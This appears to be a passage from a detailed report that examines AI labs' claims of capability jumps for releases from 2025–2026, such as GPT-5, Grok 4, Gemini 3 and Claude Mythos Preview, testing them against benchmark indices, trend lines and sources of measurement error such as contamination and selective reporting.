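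Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) distinguishes a fully private set of puzzles from a semi-private one. The semi-private set carries some risk of leaking because testers have sent it to commercial models over the internet. A model that does much better on public questions than on secret ones of equal difficulty has probably seen some of the public ones. In its cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, but the semi-private set had only 100 puzzles, so chance could explain the gap.

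OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. The set was meant for training, but using it makes the preview's results harder to compare with those of models that hadn't been trained on the puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the training helped.

A lab may also own some of the questions used to test its models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. The holdout set provides a check, because a model that had learned the other answers should do noticeably worse on it.

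Mistakes in the answer key can also hide progress, because correct answers are marked wrong. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If correct answers to all of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days before, scored 87% on the main set. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the uncorrected version would overstate Anthropic's progress, because part of the difference would come from Epoch AI's corrections.

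### Choosing what to publish

A lab that runs many tests can publish only the ones on which its new model did best. Suppose the new model is exactly as good as the old one, and chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 2 percentage points in either direction. Across 20 benchmarks, the best result will show a gain of almost 4 points on average. A launch post with five favourable results may therefore describe a model that is only slightly better than the old one, or no better. It is a warning sign when a benchmark that appeared in the lab's last few announcements is missing from this one.

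Testers also choose whether to count missing answers as wrong. At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC-AGI-1's 100 semi-private puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the other 63 as wrong gives about 30%. ARC Prize found that the puzzles the model finished first tended to be ones it got right, which made the 82% misleading, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

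The baseline can also change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that the company changed several numbers on launch day and afterwards. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15 in little more than a day.

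Those swings amount to only a few problems. Epoch AI keeps 41 problems in that tier private, and the percentages match 40 correct answers for Astra and 36, 32 and then 34 for Fable 5.1. A difference of two to four correct answers was enough to change Astra's apparent lead by half or more.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious, noting that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. The archived copies can't show which explanation is right, but they show how much a comparison can depend on the score given to a rival's model or to the lab's own older one. For example,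 OpenAI raised Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, which cut Astra's lead on those flaws from sevenfold to 3.4-fold. It then considered reversing the change because customers couldn't use the reasoning level behind the higher score.

### Tuned variants on preference leaderboards

A lab can tune a version of its model to please voters and enter it on leaderboards where people vote for the answer they prefer. Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is the usual example. According to Forlini, Meta denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

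A subtler way to gain an advantage is to test many variants privately and publish the best. If a lab tested 25 equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 rating points, the top one would score about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. To detect this, readers can check whether the name on the leaderboard exactly matches the model on sale, and whether the rating falls once the public version collects its own votes.

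### Models held back and models that are bigger

Sometimes the test is sound and the apparent jump comes from the release date, as with Lab C's nine-month gap in the first section's invented series. Holding a model back can also make a real jump disappear. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026, more than three months before the public version, Fable 5, landed half a point above Epoch AI's trend line. In February the line was about four points lower, so a model with the same score would have been 4.5 points above it, or nearly four months ahead. (The early version may have been weaker, so this is an upper estimate.)

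Previews distort the record in the other direction. Someone who dates o3 to its December 2024 preview credits OpenAI with a capability four months before customers could use any version of the model.

Large gaps between model sizes can also produce a step. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each was roughly eight times as big as the last. Wei and colleagues describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that a different design might be needed, but PaLM's largest version later clearly beat chance without one. A chart of each lab's best model would show a sudden improvement, much of which came from spending more on one training run.

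A lab can accurately call a larger model a leap in capability, because the model really is more capable. But the leap doesn't establish a new rate of progress, since, as Todd suggested, the lab may be unable to repeat the increase. Comparing the new model with older ones of similar size or running cost, and with smaller models from the same period, helps to separate the effect of size from faster progress. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, stayed close to Anthropic's trend, while Mythos Preview, announced days earlier, was well above it. One would expect this if size accounted for much of the difference, although Anthropic might also have used different training methods for the two models.

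### Jumps that the test can't show

A strong scaffold can saturate a test early, hiding large differences between models. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source kit for building scaffolds, reported that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. With scaffolds this good, the test can't distinguish Opus 5 from Astra, even though Astra scored about twice as high with the standard software.

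A test that is too hard also hides progress. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, where the weaker o4-mini also scored under 3%. A lab that replaces a saturated benchmark with a much harder one may therefore go from a test that every model does well on to one that every model fails, and it will have no earlier scores on the new test unless it runs its old models on it.

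## Releases of 2025 and 2026 checked against measurement

The table below applies the method to seven models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between February 2025 and October 2026. Most set a record on at least one measure, but public scores don't show that any of them beat the trend.

The scores for the four 2025 models come from the ECI dataset that Epoch AI published in December 2025. They are closer than today's revised scores to what readers could have known at the time. The trend in that dataset is 15.5 points a year. The fifth column gives the change from the best earlier score by any lab, followed in brackets by the change the trend predicts for the days between the two releases. Epoch AI fitted the trend to data that include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so both models stand out from it slightly less.

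| Release | Claim | Comparator | Independent scores | Change from record (trend) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb. 27, 2025 | "our largest and best model for chat yet" | OpenAI's chat models | ECI 137.2; o1 had 142.3 | −5.1 (+3.0) | Better than GPT-4o, below the frontier |
| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | "a leap in frontier intelligence" | Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 | ECI 147.4; o3-pro had 148.8 | −1.3 (+1.2) | Record on one test, no overall jump |
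| GPT-5, Aug. 7, 2025 | "a significant leap in intelligence" | All earlier OpenAI models | ECI 150.0; o3-pro had 148.8 | +1.2 (+2.5) | Record, no jump |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov. 18, 2025 | "our most intelligent model" | Google's earlier models | ECI 154.0; GPT-5 Pro had 150.3 | +3.7 (+1.8) | Record; excess within the error |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept. 3, 2026 | "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" | Every model | ECI 166; best earlier score 162.5 | +3.5 (+3.3) | Record on the ECI, on trend |
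| Gemini 4 Argon, Sept. 30, 2026 | "our next era of frontier intelligence" | None stated | Artificial Analysis 53; Astra also 53 | 0 over Astra (no trend available) | Google caught up with OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Oct. 28, 2026 | "the new #1" (Artificial Analysis's words) | All models on that index | Nine points above Argon | No trend available | Record; too few scores to test for a jump |

### GPT-4.5: the biggest model was not the best

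GPT-4.5 took more computing power and data to train than any earlier OpenAI release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), claims only that the model is the company's best "for chat", and the scores support that. GPT-4.5 scored more than seven ECI points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question, which equals a lead of roughly 50 to 95 Elo points.

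But GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, and their error ranges don't overlap. OpenAI's own table shows the same weakness. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 38.0% and 61.0%.

OpenAI's claim in the post that GPT-4.5 is "a more general-purpose, innately smarter model" than o1 and o3-mini is harder to defend. "Innately" presumably means without reasoning step by step, and GPT-4.5 did have the highest ECI score at the time among models that answer that way. But the claim would have misled anyone who took "smarter" to mean better at solving hard problems.

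OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes the model as "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet," which is a better phrase because tests can measure knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 62.5% for GPT-4.5, 47% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also did less than usual to raise expectations. Quartz reported that Sam Altman described the model as "giant" and "expensive" and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks.

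### GPT-5: a small step from o3, a large one from GPT-4

OpenAI claimed a leap over "all our previous models", so the most important comparison is with the strongest of them, o3. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 and scored 3.2 points higher, compared with the 4.8 expected from the trend. METR's 50% time horizon grew from 91 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5, an increase of 50%, while a doubling every 129 days would have produced 84%. GPT-5 made about two-thirds of the expected progress on both scales, when the time horizon is measured in doublings.

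That doesn't establish a slowdown. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, but o3's could be anywhere from 143.9 to 148.9, so the gain could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 6.1 points. Measured from o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer, the gain was 1.2 points in 58 days.

GPT-5 was also 24 points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023, an average gain of about ten points a year. That average is low partly because GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it appeared. No model in the dataset beat it until Claude 3 Opus, nearly a year later.

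Both comparisons are correct, but they apply to different customers. o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the 24-point gain, so someone who used o3 every day got a small improvement. But GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and the gap between those two was about 20 points. That gap overstates the change for many users, because the index score is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while ChatGPT answers most questions with a faster model. If OpenAI had written "a significant leap over GPT-4o", the claim would have been easy to defend.

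The ECI is an index of benchmark scores, so it would also barely register some of the large improvements in cost and honesty that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. In the launch post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens. When the company removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

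### Grok 4 and the choice of scale

xAI made the boldest claims of 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the first sentence calls the model "the most intelligent model in the world." The livestream version was "smartest AI in the world", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

On the ECI, Grok 4 was 1.3 points behind o3-pro, which was a month older. Their error ranges overlap a lot, so Grok 4 might have been ahead, but the index doesn't support the claim. xAI also launched Grok 4 Heavy, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Some of the most impressive scores in the post are Heavy's, including 50.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The claim may have been true of Heavy, but the December dataset doesn't include that model.

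xAI used the word "leap" to describe Grok 4 and said the model scored 15.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, nearly double the roughly 8.6% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The nonprofit that runs the test confirmed Grok 4's score.

At the low end of a test, a small gain in capability can nearly double a score. Going from 8.6% to 15.9% doubles the odds of solving a puzzle. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, that corresponds to about 3.5 ECI points, or a little under three months of progress. Grok 4 led Claude Opus 4 by 4.4 points on the ECI. The puzzle score and the index are therefore consistent, and they suggest a gain of ordinary size over a rival that wasn't the strongest available.

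xAI did improve a lot on its own earlier models. Grok 4 was 6.7 points above Grok-3 mini, the company's previous best in the dataset, when the trend predicted 3.9 for the 91 days between their listed dates. That is a possible level jump for the lab, though the excess is within the error. It nearly disappears if the clock starts in February, when xAI first announced the Grok 3 models. xAI's explanation was scale. It had run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with more than ten times the compute used before, and it described the gains during that run as smooth.

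Grok 4 set a record on METR's time horizon but not on the ECI. Its horizon was 110 minutes, ahead of o3's 91, though the ranges are very wide, at 48 to 232 minutes for Grok 4 and 46 to 163 for o3. Much of the disagreement also comes from which models each list includes. In the dataset, o3-pro has an ECI score but no time horizon, and Grok 4 was slightly ahead of plain o3 on the ECI too. The METR record was not a jump, because the horizon grew by about 20% in the 84 days after o3, when the trend predicted 57%.

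Other pairs of models show a real disagreement between the two scales:

| Models | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 142.3 and 146.2 | 39 and 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 and 149.9 | 137 and 289 minutes |

Google's model scored nearly four points higher than o1 on the ECI but showed no gain in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5 on the ECI and had more than twice its time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly long software tasks, while the ECI covers many kinds of question, so a lab that concentrates on coding agents will tend to look better on METR's chart. The error ranges overlap in both pairs, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, a lab in Anthropic's position could honestly have announced a doubling in time horizon, while a critic using the ECI could just as honestly have reported no progress beyond GPT-5.

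### Gemini 3 Pro: the largest excess of 2025

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a jump. It scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5 Pro, which had set the previous record 42 days earlier. That gain was twice what the trend predicted, and the extra 1.9 points equal about six weeks of progress at the trend's rate.

The evidence is still too weak to call Gemini 3 Pro a jump. Its range starts at 151.5, slightly overlapping GPT-5 Pro's, which ends at 152.5, and an excess of 1.9 points is smaller than the combined error. The September 2026 scores later put the model exactly on the earlier line. It was also close to Google's own trend, with a gain of 7.8 points in the five months after the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a predicted 6.5.

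Measurements supported Google's superlatives better than xAI's. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's chief executive, Pichai, called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent model", and Gemini 3 Pro led every broad ranking checked here. It was first on the ECI and on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. VentureBeat reported that it was also first on the Artificial Analysis index with 73 points, up from ninth place and 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

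Further down the same post, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called the LMArena result a "breakthrough score of 1501 Elo." They didn't give the previous record in that sentence, and the score may stand out mainly because it is just over 1,500. They compared Gemini 3 Pro with every model on LMArena, but only with Google's older model on SWE-bench Verified, where they wrote that it "greatly outperforms 2.5 Pro", with a score of 76.2%. Google's own comparison table put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead on that test, at 77.2%.

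Google used "step-change" only for Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. Deep Think scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they scored 93.8% and 91.9%, a difference of about four questions. Neither gain looks like a step change. The best evidence for the phrase is Deep Think's score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where 15.9% had been a commercial record in July. But Google announced Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro on the same day, so the phrase describes the effect of extra reasoning, not how fast Google's models were improving.

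### GPT-6 Astra: on trend overall

Astra scored 166 on the ECI, within a point of the trend line, so it ended the short stall that followed June's record and brought the frontier back to the earlier trend. Greg Brockman's "generational leap" doesn't show up on this index. The score doesn't rule out the jump in hacking ability that OpenAI claimed, because the ECI could easily miss a gain confined to one field.

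The claim that Astra was the most intelligent model in the world depends on the index. Astra had the highest ECI score so far but trailed an Anthropic model on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than four weeks after Astra, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored almost as high and cost under a quarter as much per task. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Astra 53 points and GPT-6.1 Sol 52.

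The 53 differs from the 61.2 on OpenAI's launch page, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests in the meantime. A change of tests also explains why Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 in November 2025 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30 in September 2026. Anyone who compared scores from different editions would wrongly conclude that Google's models had become much worse.

### Gemini 4 and Google's internal index

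*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) is subtitled "Our next era of frontier intelligence." The subtitle gives no measure or point of comparison, so nothing could show it to be false. Google opened the model to everyone on October 13 with a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and subtitled "Built to solve your hardest problems."

That second post did make a checkable claim, that Argon outperforms "other frontier models." The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) found the rivals' names only in images. In Google's 19-row table, Argon was first on 13 rows, tied on one and behind on five, and Google had produced Argon's score itself on ten of them. The Stochastic Parrot is an automated fact-checking site, so its counts are worth double-checking, but they suggest that Argon beat its rivals on most of the tests Google chose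 and trailed on about a quarter.

Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 points, the same as Astra. The size of Argon's gain over Google's earlier models depends on which one it is compared with. Argon scored 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model, which was more than seven months old. It scored 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from Google's smaller and cheaper line.

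Much of the gain came in areas where Google had been weak. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work through a computer's command line, Argon scored 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists ten tests in the index, so if they all counted equally, Terminal-Bench 4 would account for about five of the 23 points. Some of the rest came from a change in behaviour. When Argon doesn't know a fact, it usually says so, and it gives a wrong answer in 15% of such cases, compared with 51% for Astra. Argon became more reliable even though it answered 50% of the factual questions correctly, five percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

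The test conditions also differed. Artificial Analysis ran Argon with a new feature of Google's software that lets a model reason through up to a million tokens without timing out. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, so few tasks can have come close to the limit, but the feature may have kept some of the longest attempts from timing out.

Google has a better tool for testing a jump, an internal index with past scores for comparison. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."

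These statements are compatible if Google spent unusually heavily on one model, which could put that model above the line while the pace of research stayed the same. Artificial Analysis's scores are consistent with this account but can't confirm it. They show a large gain for Google but none over the frontier, and three Google models on one edition of an index are too few for a trend line. Outsiders also can't recalculate Google's index or separate the effect of compute from that of better research.

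Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), only 28 days after Argon's announcement. That doesn't look like the drift back towards the trend that should follow a one-off increase in spending. But four weeks is too short for a useful estimate of pace, and Google may have developed the two models side by side. If Carbon is larger or costs more to run, that explains part of the nine-point gap.

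Google's public explanation has also shifted. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Research may have sped up after October, or the statements may differ because one was made in a safety report and the other in an interview. Finding no acceleration is convenient in a safety report, where the opposite could bring new obligations, while AI that improves itself makes a good story in an interview. The most useful evidence would be scores on the internal index for Carbon and later models, especially if Google published the whole series.

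### Which claims held up

Claims that named a test and a score matched measurement best. ARC Prize confirmed Grok 4's 15.9% and verified Deep Think's 45.1%, and LMArena's ranking supported Google's claim of first place. Such claims can still mislead when the tested system differs from the released one, as happened with o3's preview scores and Llama 4's leaderboard entry.

Labs' claims that a new model beat one of their older models also matched measurement, provided the lab named a suitable older model, though such claims are easy to satisfy. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, GPT-5 beat o3, and Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

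The claim "best in the world" held for Gemini 3 Pro on all three broad rankings. For Astra, it depended on which index was used, and the ECI did not support it for Grok 4.

Descriptions that implied a break in the trend matched the measurements least well. The ECI gains of GPT-5 and Grok 4 were smaller than expected from ordinary progress, and Astra's was about as large as expected. This is weaker evidence against the labs than it seems, because the test could have confirmed only a very large jump. The combined error on two scores is typically three or four points, or about three months of progress, and labs now release models so often that few models beat the previous record by that much. A real jump equal to six weeks of progress would look the same as Gemini 3 Pro's result.

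Longer periods are more informative. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best ECI score rose 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. That is roughly the pace Epoch AI had measured before most of these models existed, although launch announcements during this period used the terms "leap" and "new era".

### How soon outsiders could check

Scores on single benchmarks and simple averages were available almost immediately. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2025) quotes ARC Prize's post of July 10, the day after the launch, confirming Grok 4's score. Willison (2025) wrote in *Grok 4* the same day that he still could not find xAI's own results in writing, and that he couldn't tell whether the scores shown on the livestream belonged to Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy.

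Artificial Analysis published Argon's score on the day Google announced the model, 13 days before most customers could use it. Testers usually need early access from the lab to publish results this fast, so the lab has some control over who can check its claims on launch day.

The ECI takes a little longer because Epoch AI needs results from at least four benchmarks. Its December 2025 dataset included Gemini 3 Flash, which Google had released on December 17, so the delay for that model was at most two weeks. METR's time horizons appeared less predictably. The same dataset included time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out one day and six days after Gemini 3 Pro, but none for Gemini 3 Pro itself. A month after Gemini 3 Pro's launch, readers could check Google's claim to general intelligence against three rankings, but they had no METR figure for how well the model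 handled long tasks. Its predecessor had done no better than o1 on such tasks.

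## Claude Mythos Preview: a claimed step change examined

The abstract of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap in scores" over Claude Opus 4.6. The chapter on hacking separately calls the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation." Anthropic found it much better than earlier models both at finding flaws in software and at building *exploits*, or working ways to take advantage of those flaws.

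| | "A striking leap in scores" | "A step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's earlier models |
| Domain | Many benchmarks | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Measure | Benchmark scores | Previously unknown flaws found in real software; no rate given |
| Time elapsed | Not stated; 61 days | Not stated; 61 days |
| Test conditions | Vary by benchmark | Working alone with tools and little human steering |
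| What would show it false | Small gains on most benchmarks | Earlier models doing nearly as well under the same conditions |

The first claim describes a capability jump only if the difference was larger than 61 days of ordinary progress would bring.

### Scores on individual benchmarks

The size of the gain varies a lot from test to test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search, compared with a previous best of 46.4%. *How good is Mythos?* puts that only 1.2 months ahead of the trend across all labs, because scores on the test were already rising fast. The post finds a lead of about three months on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, and none on OSWorld, which tests computer use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, beat Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (82.7% to 82%).

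Mythos Preview's most dramatic result, a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, is also its least trustworthy. By the same method, the score is ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the faulty tests reject correct answers that lack a detail the problem never specified. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones.

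A model can score well on a public coding benchmark by remembering the published solutions. Anthropic tested for this and concluded that memorization was not a primary explanation for the gains. Its detector is an AI judge that estimates how likely it is that the model memorized each solution. The post's author read the median estimates off Anthropic's chart as 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, which is odd because SWE-bench Pro uses problems chosen to make leaks less likely. Either the newer test has leaked too or the detector isn't reliable, and both possibilities weaken the best of the public coding results.

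### The gain on Anthropic's index

Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, depends less on any one test. The company measured a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 on the index, depending on which earlier release it used as the breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind both ends of that range. Progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, where Mythos Preview is the only model after the break.

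The higher figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's chart. At 67.4 points a year, a model would gain about 11 points in 61 days, but the post's author read a gain of only about eight off the chart, from roughly 153 to 161. That gain would make the ratio about 3. The author noticed the mismatch and suspected a misreading of the chart. The "eight months" in the post's title comes from the higher ratio, while a gain of eight points equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate.

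The distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure. The Opus 4.7 system card puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, which equals about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

Anthropic said that the model's "error bars are quite large" because most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for it. In a later recalculation, Anthropic scored the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. The lower bound is only 2.7 points below the estimate, so error in the score seems unlikely to account for the 5.8-point excess.

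It is less reliable than it looks because of how Anthropic calculates the interval. The company refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If each refit simply leaves out the other 20%, the results vary too little, which makes the interval too narrow. For an ordinary average, it would be about half as wide as a standard bootstrap interval. Doubling the 2.7 points gives 5.4, which leaves the excess barely outside the error, even before adding the uncertainty in the line. A level jump on this index is therefore probable but not certain.

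Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend also depends on the date used. *How good is Mythos?* objects that analysts date other models from general release but date Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Anthropic first sold a model of this class to everyone on June 9. By then the earlier trend line had risen another 2.3 points, so a model with Mythos Preview's score would have been about 3.5 points above it, or three months ahead.

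### The time horizon

METR couldn't determine whether Claude Mythos Preview was a step change. It tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR said this was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12.0 hours. METR's trend of one doubling every 129 days predicts 16.6 hours for a model released 61 days later. METR's result is compatible with a horizon of 16 hours, which would be no jump, and with one of 55 hours, which would put the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

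METR's estimate counts somewhat against the highest forecasts. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the AECI gain into a time horizon and got 87 hours. Todd's similar conversion gave about 40 hours, which is within METR's interval. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the method would lower recent 50% horizons, and that many would raise the 80% horizons.

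The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it depends on shorter tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated that METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 had doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. One model can't shift such an estimate far, but the shorter doubling time suggests that Mythos Preview was somewhat above METR's trend.

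### The Claude models that followed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several important benchmarks. Opus 4.7 and the next Opus model were both ordinary releases on the AECI.

| Model | Announced | Position against the pre-Mythos AECI line |
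|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | 5.8 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 1.0 point above, within the usual error |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | On the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Mythos 5's scores therefore apply to both, except where Fable 5's safeguards intervene.

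Mythos 5 scored 161.29 on the AECI, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. The old trend predicts a gain of 2.3 points for the 63 days between them. This matches Lab A in the first section's invented series, which jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic reached the same conclusion, describing the old trend line as "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump."

One later model can't establish that, though. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, Mythos 5 would have gained 4.7 points instead of 2.4, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in its score, which is four points in each direction. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement." But METR also said the tasks couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities and that its judgment drew partly on information from Anthropic.

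Mythos 5.1, which followed by early September, adds a little more evidence. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its system card, describes the model's AECI score as "right on its Mythos-era trend." If that trend has the old slope at a higher level, the jump lasted for months without progress accelerating. If the trend is drawn only through the Mythos models, its slope could be different, and the description would be weaker evidence against an acceleration.

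On Epoch AI's public index, the later models look like ordinary progress for the field. Fable 5 scored almost exactly on the trend line for all labs, and Claude Opus 5 scored 1 to 2.5 points below it.

### Four explanations for the general gain

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview is a bigger model. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it may be about five times larger, and leaked material described a new tier of Claude models above Opus. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both fell on the old line, and the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, saw Opus 4.7's position as support for this explanation.

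Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers, but it's unclear why those advances didn't improve Opus 4.7 too. They may work only in larger models, or Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before it had them. Opus 5 is some evidence that size doesn't fully explain the gains. Its public score was roughly two points above the trend line for Anthropic's pre-Fable models, whose scores usually differed from that line by about 1.4 points. If Opus 5 is the same size as earlier Opus models, the smaller tier had also begun to rise above the trend.

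Anthropic might also have been catching up with its rivals. Todd's *How good is Mythos?* estimates Mythos Preview's score on the public index from published results and Epoch AI's code. The estimate is 160.35 on the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses, or 161.5 after replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests. Those scores put the model one or two months ahead of the field, though the lower one is compatible with no lead. Todd adds that even about 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic made a mistake in anchoring its scale.

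But catching up can't explain why Mythos Preview gained about eight points on Anthropic's index, because that comparison involves only Anthropic's models.

Benchmark selection may account for part of that gain. Anthropic called it the greatest uncertainty in the AECI, because a different reasonable set of tests could raise or lower the model's score. When the company removed groups of benchmarks, the upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other long tasks, while progress at the top of the public index depends more on mathematics.

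Public estimates put Mythos Preview between 5.1 and 6.3 points above Opus 4.6, which scored 155.2, compared with a gain of about eight points on the AECI. Ordinary progress accounts for a little over two points of either gain. The unexplained part is therefore three or four points on public benchmarks, equivalent to about three months of ordinary progress, and nearly six points on the AECI, equivalent to five months. Anthropic's choice of tests could easily explain the difference between the two estimates, though both have errors of several points.

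The last possibility is that Anthropic's research sped up. If so, the gap above the old trend line should have kept growing, but Mythos 5 was no further above it than Mythos Preview. This is evidence against an acceleration that began in April and continued through the next release, but not against one that began later. The models Anthropic had in development by October are the subject of a separate dispute.

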